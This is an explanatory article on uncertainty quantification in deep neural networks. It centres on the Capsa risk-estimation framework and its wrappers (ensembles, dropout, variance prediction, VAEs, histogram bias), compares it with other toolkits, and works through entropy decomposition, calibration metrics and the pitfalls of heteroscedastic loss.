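# Quantifying uncertainty and risk in deep neural networks: Capsa and the wider set of risk estimators

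## What a network's confidence leaves out

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning concerned with how far a user should trust a particular prediction. A deep neural network, the type of model behind most current image, speech and language systems, returns an answer for any input, whether it is a sharp photograph, a blurred one, or a picture of something absent from its training examples. The answer looks the same in each case. Researchers therefore attach a second number to each prediction, a *risk estimate*, which should be high where the prediction is unreliable. Average accuracy does not show which individual predictions are unreliable. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient who cares much more about how reliable a test result is in her own case than about how the test does on average.

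*Capsa* (Lolla, Elistratov and colleagues, 2023) presented a software framework, also called Capsa, from the MIT spinout Themis AI. It converts an existing network into one that reports several risk estimates alongside its usual output. Lolla and colleagues wanted a framework because earlier methods required heavy engineering changes, often worked only in particular settings and did not combine easily. Three years later, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) still described the available tools as scattered and incompatible.

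### From examples to a probability

In supervised training, the developer starts with a list of inputs, each paired with the correct output, such as photographs labeled with the animal they show or road scenes labeled with the distance to the car ahead. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A *loss* measures how bad each output is, and training changes the weights little by little to lower the average loss over the list. The developer wants a low expected loss on new inputs, which the average over the list only estimates. The weights that best fit the training examples will normally differ from those that would work best on new inputs, and the developer cannot tell how much the difference matters for any given input.

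A network that sorts inputs into classes ends with one score per class. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Together, these probabilities are the network's *predictive distribution* for that input, and practitioners usually call the largest one the network's confidence. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so training pushes that probability towards 1 on every training example.

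The softmax probabilities always add up to 1 over the listed classes, so the network splits the full probability among cat, dog and horse even when the photograph shows a teapot. Giving each class a third would be sensible, but nothing in training pushed the network towards that output. The probabilities also depend on the size of the scores. Multiplying the three scores above by five keeps their proportions the same but raises the cat's probability from 0.67 to 0.993.

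Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network becomes nearly certain of its prediction when almost any input is scaled up far enough. The ReLU is a simple function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built on it divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and applies a linear formula within each. Scaling an input up moves it outwards in a straight line, and after some distance it enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the top score's lead keeps growing and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two classes share the same linear coefficients in a region.

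The theorem doesn't strictly apply to photographs, because pixel values have an upper limit, so Hein and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 0.80 on the house numbers, compared with 0.95 on new CIFAR-10 pictures. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives a more extreme single example, in which a standard network misclassified a rotated handwritten digit as a 6 with 99.95% confidence. This example shows that such errors happen, but not how often.

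Softmax confidence is still useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) notes that it detects them with an AUROC (defined below) of 75% to 99%, where guessing gets 50%, and that modifications designed for the task typically add only 1% to 5%. The paper attributes this to the way a deep network learns features that distinguish its own classes. An unfamiliar picture seldom contains those features in the usual combinations, so the signals reaching the last layer tend to be weaker or oddly mixed, and the softmax spreads probability more evenly across the classes. The paper also reports that failures are more often caused by unfamiliar pictures that resemble a known class in the last layer than by the runaway extrapolation described in the theorem. This ability to detect unfamiliar inputs is a by-product of training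 the network to classify, and it is not guaranteed.

Confidence can mislead on familiar inputs too. A model is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches the observed frequency, so that answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Guo and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that calibration had got worse even as error rates fell. That no longer holds in general, though people still repeat it as if it did. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models stay much better calibrated than older ones when the pictures change in character. But classifiers can still give extreme probabilities. In *ADS-C* (2026), the median top probability of a CIFAR-10 classifier exceeded 0.99999. For those probabilities to be calibrated, the classifier could make at most about one error in 100,000 on the more confident half of its inputs. The standard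 test set holds only 10,000 pictures, too few to confirm such a low error rate.

### Noise, ignorance and thin data

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities would not show whether more information could reduce the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% probability in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the second question.

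The coin illustrates *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more examples of the same kind. Lolla and colleagues include mislabelled examples and classes that look alike in this category. The Swahili word illustrates *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. This category includes unfamiliar inputs and cases that are hard to learn. Either kind of uncertainty can produce a softmax output of 0.5.

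The difference may not matter if a system has to answer at once. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that a forced choice may depend only on the probabilities, wherever they come from. The difference does matter once the system can decline, wait or ask for more data, because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. It is worth paying people to look up another thousand Swahili words, but not to record another thousand coin tosses.

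Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the set-up. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, uses the coin flip as an example. If we measure exactly how the thumb flicks the coin, physics determines how it lands, and the only problem left is the epistemic one of learning the physics. Henning's more practical example is the inspection of manufactured parts. If dust and an impurity look the same from the camera's angle, more labelled pictures will not help the network, but a worker can turn the part over and look again. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible given these inputs and this type of model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and call the division a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

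Epistemic uncertainty can arise because the developer found poor weights for a suitable type of model, or because they picked a type of model that could not fit the truth with any weights. Most methods address only the choice of weights. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the wrong type of model is hard to treat formally and that analyses often leave it out.

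Capsa adds another risk, *representation bias*, in which some combinations of features are much rarer than others in the training data. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) report that about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They cite a 2017 study by Shankar and colleagues in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from countries such as Pakistan or India.

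Lolla and colleagues distinguish this from an imbalance in the labels. A developer might collect 500 smiling faces and 500 unsmiling ones and still have only a handful of smiling women in dim light. The problem can also occur when the sampling is careful. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a faithful sample, and the network will probably still handle it less well. "Bias" in this sense refers to how densely the data cover each region, which is only part of what people mean by unfair treatment. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who improves a smile detector's results for women by collecting more pictures of women, because the detector had too few to learn from. A colleague tries the same with a model of job candidates, but it doesn't help, because the fault lies in the ratings the model learns from, which are a poor measure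 of actual qualification.

Representation bias and epistemic uncertainty overlap, since a network has less data to learn from where examples are scarce. They are still separate quantities, because representation bias describes the training set, and a rare combination of features may be easy to predict.

### Dividing the uncertainty in two

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty requires more than one predictive distribution per input. These usually come from an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. The networks should agree where the data are sufficient to determine the predictive distribution, but they can differ elsewhere, so their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty.

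The standard calculation uses *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A yes-or-no question at 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two answers, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. Now take M models with predictive distributions p₁ to p_M and let p̄ be their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

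The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members represents the aleatoric part, because if we knew which member was right, its entropy would be the only uncertainty left. The remainder, I, is the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of model, and represents the epistemic part. It equals the average divergence of the members from p̄, so it is zero when they all agree.

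Two models and one yes-or-no question are enough to see the formula at work.

| Probability of "yes" from each model | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the second row, the average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, which gives a total of 1 bit, as in the first row. But each model has an entropy of only −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the models. The averaged prediction is 50% in each of the first three rows, so someone who saw only that average could not tell them apart.

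The table also suggests that the formula can mislabel uncertainty. Two people who speak no Swahili would each answer 50% about *kichwa*, and the formula would count their ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty. Two networks that make the same confident mistake would fall in the last row, with no epistemic uncertainty. The equation is not in dispute, but Wimmer and colleagues doubt that its two terms should be called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

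When the output is a number rather than a class (a *regression* problem), variance takes the place of entropy. Each member m now outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and with μ̄ for the average of the means,

total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average of the ensemble members' variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. Suppose one network estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away, with a variance of 1, and another estimates 24 metres, with a variance of 9. The aleatoric part is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Each mean is 2 metres from their average of 22, so the epistemic part is 2² = 4. The total variance is 9 square metres, which gives a standard deviation of 3 metres.

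### Scoring a risk estimate

A test set records the right answer for each input. With a few exceptions, such as datasets in which many people labelled every item, it does not record how uncertain a good model should be. Researchers therefore judge risk estimates indirectly, using measures that assess different properties.

*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true outcome, averaged over the test set. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the true outcome contributes 0.11 to the average, a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30, and a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.91. NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can ruin an otherwise good score. In regression, the model outputs a probability density, which can exceed 1, so NLL can be negative. A normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1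 gives an NLL of −1.38 if its mean is exactly right and 11.1 if the mean is off by 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1, the same error gives only 1.04.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. With more than two classes, the squared differences are summed over the classes. The Brier score penalizes bad forecasts less than NLL does, because the penalty for a single yes-or-no forecast cannot exceed 1. Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that reporting a probability other than the true one cannot improve the expected score. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9.

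*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures only calibration. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. For example, a network might make 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 at a confidence of 0.6, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. If all 100 predictions go into one bin, however, the average confidence and the share correct are both 0.78, so the ECE is 0. Gillis and Trappenberg warn about this sensitivity to the bins. They add that a model can be well calibrated but uninformative, for example if it gives every question a 50% chance of yes when half the answers are yes, and that good calibration on familiar data is a weak guide to what happens when the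 data change.

The last two measures use only the order in which risk estimates rank the cases, not the size of the estimates. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. "Positive" may mean an unfamiliar input or a wrong answer, depending on what the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose two unfamiliar inputs have risk estimates of 0.8 and 0.4, and three familiar ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The unfamiliar input ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving all five estimates would not change the AUROC, so a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration. AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the threshold for an alarm.

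The *accuracy–rejection curve* is used to evaluate *selective prediction*, in which a system answers only when its risk estimate is low enough. The evaluator ranks the test cases by risk, removes the riskiest ones step by step, and plots the accuracy on those that remain. Suppose a model gets eight of ten cases right, and its two errors rank first and fourth in risk. Accuracy starts at 80% and rises to 89% after the first rejection. It falls to 88% and then 86% as two correct answers are removed, and reaches 100% after the fourth rejection. With a ranking unrelated to the errors, accuracy would stay near 80%. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the same information as a plot of error against the share of cases answered.

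Hofman and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. This area depends on both the model's overall accuracy and how well it ranks cases by risk. A model that is right 90% of the time and ranks its cases at random has an expected area of about 0.90, so it can score higher than a less accurate model whose risk estimates are far better.

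## How Capsa turns a network into one that reports risk

Ensembles and the other estimators in Capsa are older than the framework itself, which automates the work of building them into a network. Lolla and colleagues write the conversion as an operation Φ on the original network f, whose weights are W:

g = Φ_θ(f_W)

ŷ, R = g(x)

θ is the list of the kinds of risk the developer wants to know about. The new network g takes the same input x as the original network and returns a prediction ŷ and a set of risk estimates R. A version of Φ that handles a single kind of risk is called a *wrapper*.

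A developer can wrap a network with one line of code. In *Introduction to Capsa* (2023), a programming exercise from MIT Introduction to Deep Learning, students start with a small network that predicts a number y from a number x. They pass this network to a wrapper, train the result with the usual commands, and read the prediction and the risk estimate from the output.

### The four steps

Capsa first selects a *feature extractor*, which by default is the whole network except its last layer. In an image classifier, the extractor turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into class scores. Several wrappers can use the same features, so there is no need to train a separate network for each kind of risk.

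Capsa next changes the existing layers. For Monte Carlo dropout, it inserts layers that switch off random units, so the same input gives a slightly different output on each run. For a Bayesian neural network, it replaces each fixed weight with a distribution and draws a new value from it whenever the network runs.

The third step adds new parts to the original network. A part may be as small as a layer that outputs a standard deviation or as large as a full copy of the network. It may also be a *decoder*, which is trained to rebuild the input from the features.

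Finally, Capsa combines the developer's loss with any loss the method needs. A decoder, for example, is trained on its errors in reconstructing the input. Capsa puts all these changes in a custom training step, so the developer's commands stay the same.

Most methods need only some of the steps. Lolla and colleagues describe five wrappers as follows.

| Wrapper | Changes to the network | Added models | Changes to the loss | Risk estimate |
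|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | None | Extra copies of the network | N losses and N optimizers for N members | Variance of the members' outputs |
| Mean and variance | Layers for the standard deviation | None | NLL in regression; training on randomly perturbed class scores in classification | Predicted variance |
| VAE | None | Decoder | Rebuilding error plus a KL term | Error in rebuilding the input |
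| Dropout | Dropout layers after fully connected or convolutional layers | None | None | Variance over T runs |
| Histogram bias | Histogram recalculated after every batch | None | None | Joint probability of the input's features |

An optimizer updates the network's weights. The KL term keeps the VAE's compressed features close to a simple reference distribution. Capsa builds the decoder by reversing the layers of the feature extractor, but Lolla and colleagues say it does this automatically only "when possible". Other architectures presumably need a decoder designed by hand.

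The last column mixes quantities that a developer cannot compare directly. A predicted variance is in squared units of the output, such as square metres for a distance, while a rebuilding error depends on the units of the input. Unlike the other scores, the histogram score signals risk when it is low, because a high bias score in the MIT exercise means that there are plenty of training data near the input. The exercise also plots the aleatoric band at two standard deviations but multiplies the ensemble's epistemic output by 20 to draw its band. A system that uses several of these numbers therefore needs a separate threshold for each, or a way to put them on one scale.

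### Combining wrappers

Capsa combines wrappers by giving them one shared feature extractor, or *backbone*, and making every change to existing layers that any wrapper requires. It then attaches the wrappers' added parts in parallel or in series and trains everything together.

When wrappers run in parallel, each uses the shared features to produce its own risk estimate. A developer might get a predicted variance from one added layer and a reconstruction error from a decoder in the same run. In series, one wrapper goes around another. For example, an ensemble around a variance predictor consists of N networks that each output a mean and a variance. Averaging the N variances gives a steadier aleatoric estimate than a single network would. Lolla and colleagues also treat the N outputs as a mixture of normal distributions, which accounts for the disagreement between the means as well.

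One added part can also produce two estimates. Lolla and colleagues used a single VAE on images of faces to estimate both epistemic uncertainty, from the reconstruction error, and representation bias, from the density of the compressed features. The second estimate required no extra computation.

According to the paper, Capsa can merge a VAE and dropout into one number either by taking a weighted sum of their variances or by running the VAE N times with dropout active and treating the results as N normal distributions. Someone must choose the weights for the sum, and the ranking of risky inputs may depend on that choice.

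Ensembles gain little from the shared backbone. If the members shared nearly all their weights, their predictions could differ only slightly, so the ensemble wrapper makes copies of the network. Capsa automates their training and runs them in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. On the paper's eight small regression datasets, ensembles took about two to three times as long to train as dropout.

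### Dropout and variance prediction in one network

The network in the MIT exercise is small enough to show how dropout and variance prediction fit together. It has one input, three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units each, and one output, with 2,209 parameters in total. The hidden layers form the feature extractor, which turns the input x into 32 features.

The dropout wrapper puts a dropout layer after each hidden layer. At a dropout rate of 10%, about three of the 32 units in each layer are off during each run. The variance wrapper adds a second output layer, which takes the same 32 features as input and has 33 parameters. The original output layer gives the mean of a normal distribution, and the new one gives its standard deviation.

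Dropout needs no loss of its own, so the network trains on the variance wrapper's NLL. For each training example, the network switches off a random set of units and computes a mean and a standard deviation. Training then adjusts both output layers and, through them, the shared hidden layers to lower the NLL.

The network makes a prediction by running T times on the same x, with different units switched off each time. Suppose T is 3, and the runs give means of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 and variances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. The prediction is the average of the means, 2.3. If we treat the runs as members of an ensemble, the aleatoric uncertainty is the average variance, 0.12, and the epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the means, 0.06. So g returns ŷ = 2.3 and R = (0.12, 0.06).

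Three runs are too few to estimate variance reliably. A code example from Hofman and colleagues uses 50 runs for dropout, and each run takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction. The variance layer produces its estimate in one run.

### What the conversion costs

A network wrapped with Capsa usually has to be trained again, although Elaheh Ahmadi, chief executive of Themis AI, said in a talk for MIT Startup Exchange that two extra lines of code were enough to get all the benefits of Capsa. In the MIT exercise, students train every wrapped network for 30 passes through the data, the same number as for the original network.

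An unofficial copy of the *Capsa Documentation* lists the training that each of four wrappers needs. The aleatoric wrapper requires training after wrapping, and the guide advises against training the network beforehand. One epistemic wrapper also requires training after wrapping. The guide only recommends it for the other, which uses little memory, runs slowly and gives low-quality estimates. This description fits Monte Carlo dropout. The fourth wrapper requires training both before and after wrapping. It measures what the guide calls "vacuitic" uncertainty, which is high for inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a horse shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The 2023 paper classed this uncertainty as epistemic. The guide lists no wrapper for representation bias.

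Retraining may make g's predictions differ from f's, even though the wrapper preserves most of the original structure. A company that has already tested f for use in a hospital or a car would have to test g too, because the risk estimates describe g's predictions. Retraining also requires suitable training data, which a company that bought its model may not have.

Joint training can also make the predictions worse. For each weight w in the shared backbone, Capsa adds up the gradients of all the losses and takes a step that should reduce their sum:

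w ← w − η Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂w

Here η is a small step size, and each derivative is the rate at which loss Lᵢ rises as w increases. Suppose the derivative is 0.8 for the prediction loss and −0.6 for a decoder's reconstruction loss. The sum is 0.2, so w moves only a quarter as far as the prediction loss alone would move it. If the reconstruction loss had a derivative of −1.2 instead, the sum would be −0.4, and w would move in the direction that raises the prediction loss.

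Such conflicts are plausible because the two tasks need different information. A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs can ignore the colour of the sofa behind the animal, but a decoder needs it to rebuild the picture. The balance between the tasks also depends on the scale of each loss. Measuring distances in centimetres instead of metres multiplies a squared error by 10,000 without changing the task. Lolla and colleagues describe adding the gradients but not how to balance them.

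Their experiment on estimating depth from photographs gives mixed evidence on how much this matters. The average test loss was higher with the variance wrapper than with the original network, though the results varied widely between runs. With dropout and variance prediction together, the test loss was the same as the original's. A developer could avoid the problem by freezing the backbone and training only the added parts, but the risk estimates would then depend on features the network had learned for another purpose.

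### From free library to closed product

Daniela Rus, Alexander Amini and Elaheh Ahmadi founded Themis AI in 2021, according to MIT News' *Teaching AI models what they don't know*. Rus leads MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and Amini and Ahmadi had worked in her research group. Their earlier projects included an algorithm that detected racial and gender bias in facial recognition and a study of models that predict the properties of drug candidates.

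Lolla and colleagues described Capsa as "open-source" in a 2022 workshop abstract and gave a web address for the code. In the November 2022 slides *End-to-End Robust and Trustworthy AI Solutions*, Amini announced that the company was releasing Capsa free to the public. Students in the 2023 MIT course could install it with a single command.

In July 2023, Themis AI launched Capsa Pro in a private beta for selected customers. It called the earlier public library Capsa Lite and described it as a simplified, limited version for students and researchers who wanted to learn about uncertainty estimation. It warned that Capsa Lite was not suitable for rigorous testing, evaluation or deployment. The abstract of the 2023 paper no longer calls Capsa open source, and the paper refers readers to Capsa Pro for the full functionality it describes.

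Outside researchers can test Capsa Lite, but by the company's own account a poor result would be weak evidence about the commercial product. They can also write their own versions of the estimators, such as dropout and ensembles, which come from published research. Testing these is informative about the estimators but much less so about Capsa's own contribution, the automatic conversion and composition, because the results may depend on details such as where the software inserts dropout and how it scales the losses. Checking those details requires the code, or at least permission to run it and publish the results.

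Trea's online listing *Themis AI, Inc* shows four patent applications from the company. The first, published in April 2024, concerns automated risk assessment in machine learning, and the latest, from May 2025, concerns uncertainty-aware models of sequences. A published application can explain how a method works, but it does not give other people the software to reproduce the company's results.

By June 2025, according to MIT News, many of Themis AI's customers were building large language models, and the company was helping them flag unreliable answers. It had also worked with telecom companies and with oil and gas companies that use AI to interpret seismic images. The five wrappers in the 2023 paper produce estimates that can be wrong, so none of them provides the "guarantees that the model is working correctly" that Rus told MIT News the company could offer.

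### Other toolkits

Like Capsa, *Uncertainty Wizard*, an add-on for the Keras machine learning library, automatically converts existing networks into ones that estimate uncertainty. Other toolkits differ from Capsa mainly in how much of the network they need to change and what users can do with the result.

Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2024) present Fortuna, an open-source library from Amazon with three starting points. A user who already has uncertainty estimates can pass them to a conformal method, which turns them into sets or ranges of answers with a chosen error rate. A user with a trained network can supply its outputs, and Fortuna will adjust their confidence. Both options work without access to the network's weights. The third option takes a network written in Flax, a neural network library, and trains it with a Bayesian method or as an ensemble.

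The third option takes the most work, but Detommaso and colleagues warn that the easier route, calculating epistemic estimates from a network's outputs, may be unreliable if the network learned only to give a single best answer. This supports Capsa's decision to change the network itself, even though it then has to be retrained.

Torch-Uncertainty, an open-source PyTorch library, is closer to Capsa in its emphasis on combining methods. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) organize it around *routines*, each of which handles training and evaluation for one type of task, such as classification or regression. All methods for a task run through the same routine, so a user can build an ensemble of dropout networks by choosing the right layers and transformations. At least one method requires slightly more preparation than it does in Capsa. The wrapper described in *Source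 code for torch_uncertainty.methods.mc_dropout* is for networks that already contain dropout layers, whereas Capsa inserts them.

Lafage and colleagues call easy combination of methods "an essential aspect missing from other libraries". But their comparison of libraries omits Capsa, which had offered a composition algorithm since 2022, so it doesn't show whether Torch-Uncertainty combines methods better than Capsa does. They also acknowledge that a modular design is more prone to bugs, because parts that work separately may not work together, so they use automated tests that cover about 98% of the code. Capsa faces the same difficulty whenever it combines wrappers, but outsiders cannot inspect how Capsa Pro handles it.

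Any jointly trained network can be most accurate at one point in training and best calibrated at another. Lafage and colleagues found this when they trained a network to label every pixel in street scenes. Their library, Torch-Uncertainty, can save the best version of the network for each measure or for a combination of measures, so the user can see the trade-offs between them.

The package probly, from Hofman and colleagues, separates the work into four stages. In the first, *transformation*, probly searches an existing model and replaces or adds components, much as Capsa does. It can also duplicate the model to make an ensemble. The same commands work for models from several frameworks, including PyTorch, Flax and scikit-learn.

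The second stage, *representation*, collects the model's outputs in a form that preserves the uncertainty. For example, after running a classifier 50 times with dropout, probly keeps a sample of 50 predictive distributions. Other methods produce a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions that are plausible under the model, or a set of possible answers. *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026), an article from MCML, the Munich research centre where most of the developers work, notes that of these three forms, only the sample and the credal set let a user separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

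The third stage, quantification, reduces the representation to numbers, with separate aleatoric and epistemic parts where possible. Alternatively, a decision rule can use the representation to choose an answer, decline to answer, or return a set of candidates. Capsa's basic interface, g, maps the input directly to a prediction and R. Because probly keeps the 50 distributions, a user can later calculate an entropy, a variance or another measure without running the network again. This is useful because Wimmer and colleagues doubt the standard entropy formula.

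In the fourth stage, *evaluation*, the user tests the result on a particular task, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing which examples to label next. To compare dropout with an ensemble, the user can change one line of code and keep the rest of the test the same. The code is public under the permissive MIT licence, so other researchers can check both the estimators and the comparison.

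## Aleatoric uncertainty: noise in the data

Capsa's variance wrapper uses *mean and variance estimation*, a method introduced in Nix and Weigend's *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994). The method adds a second output to a regression network. The first output predicts the mean of the target, and the second predicts the variance of the noise around it, which can differ from one input to the next. Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) gives the example of depth estimation, where a photograph of a featureless wall should get a high variance and a textured scene with clear perspective lines should get a low one.

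### Learning a variance without variance labels

The network trains on the NLL of a normal distribution. For a true value y, a predicted mean μ and a predicted variance σ², the loss is, apart from a constant,

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term falls as the variance grows, so a high variance makes an error cheaper. The second term rises with the variance, which stops the network from calling everything noisy. Suppose the error is 2. A variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. The slope of the loss explains why 4 is best:

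∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is negative while the variance is smaller than the squared error and positive once it is larger, so training moves the variance towards the squared error. The developer never has to supply a correct variance. A single large error could be bad luck, but a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so it learns an average of their squared errors. If two nearly identical inputs have errors of 1 and 3, the best shared variance is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5.

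Nix and Weigend tested the method on 1,000 artificial examples with a known noise level. On 100,000 new examples, 67.0% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for a normal distribution. The predicted standard deviation had a correlation of 0.55 with the size of the error. Even the true noise level had a correlation of only 0.58, because knowing how noisy an input is isn't enough to predict the particular error.

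The results were worse on measurements of a laser's intensity, where only 88.0% of the errors on new data were within two standard deviations. The only known noise in these measurements was a small rounding error, so the predicted variance mostly reflected how badly the network fitted the data and was not purely aleatoric.

Nix and Weigend gave the second output its own hidden layer, connected to both the input and the features used for the mean, and got worse results when it used only the mean's features. Capsa's wrapper adds only an output layer to the shared features, although joint training can adapt those features to both tasks. Kendall and Gal's network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which helps numerical stability by keeping the variance positive and avoiding division by zero.

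### Adding noise to class scores

A classifier has no squared error to learn from, so Kendall and Gal put the noise on the class scores. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each score. It then draws T noisy sets of scores, applies the softmax to each set, averages the probabilities and takes the negative logarithm for the labelled class c:

L = −ln [ (1/T) Σₜ softmax(f + σεₜ)_c ]

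Here f holds the mean scores, σ their standard deviations, and εₜ random draws from a standard normal distribution. The sampling takes little compute because the network runs only once per input. Capsa's wrapper for classifiers also samples the scores and trains on the cross-entropy, which is the NLL for classification.

Suppose a network scores cat 2 points above dog. Without noise, dog has a probability of 0.12, and the loss is 2.13 if the label is dog. Now suppose three noisy draws give cat leads of 5, 2 and −1. Dog's probability is then 0.01, 0.12 and 0.73, or 0.29 on average, and the loss falls to 1.25. If the label is cat, the same noise raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.34. Noise therefore lowers the average loss only on pictures whose labels often contradict the network's prediction.

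The loss determines σ less precisely than in regression, because it depends only on the averaged probabilities. A noise-free lead of 0.92 would also give dog a probability of 0.29, and so the same loss. An ordinary classifier can therefore represent an ambiguous picture by narrowing the lead. Kendall and Gal call classifiers that predict σ "peculiar", since any classifier already has uncertainty that varies with the input.

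### How a high variance can stop the learning

In regression, the predicted variance also controls how fast the network learns the mean:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

An error of 2 produces a gradient of size 2/0.5² = 8 if the predicted standard deviation is 0.5, but only 2/4² = 0.125 if it is 4. The second example therefore has 1/64 as much influence on the mean.

This is useful when the noise is real, since outliers no longer pull the network away from data it could fit well. Kendall and Gal report gains of 1–3% over ordinary networks, which they attribute to this effect. *Halo* (2026) gives evidence from time series that predicting the variance can improve even single-number forecasts.

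An example the network has not learned yet looks just like a noisy one. Nix and Weigend had already warned that a network could treat examples with large early errors as noise and then barely learn them. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on a sine wave with almost no noise. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve within 100,000 updates, but one trained on the NLL still missed part of it after 10 million.

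The NLL network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance large enough to cover the distance to the curve. It then began to fit the wave from one end. The variance shrank there, which made the gradients for those points larger. When the variance equals the squared error, the gradient is 1 divided by the error, so an error of 0.01 produces a gradient of 100 and an error of 0.4 produces one of 2.5. The well-fitted points came to dominate training, and by the end the other points had about as much influence as if they had been sampled a hundredth as often as they should have been.

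Seitzer and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of a sliding object, where the network assigned a high variance to the physical interactions that mattered most. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same effect for datasets where some target values are rare, and calls it "optimization laziness". Lolla and colleagues train their variance wrapper on the plain NLL, so this effect may be one reason for the wrapper's higher average loss in their depth experiment.

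### Repairs

The best-known fix, *β-NLL* from Seitzer and colleagues, multiplies each example's loss by σ²ᵝ, where β is between 0 and 1. Training treats this factor as a constant, so the gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ²⁻²ᵝ. For the error of 2 above, the gradient's size changes as follows.

| β | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain NLL) | 8 | 0.125 | 64 |
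| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 (as with squared error) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The variance still moves towards the squared error, because the factor scales the slope but does not change where it reaches zero.

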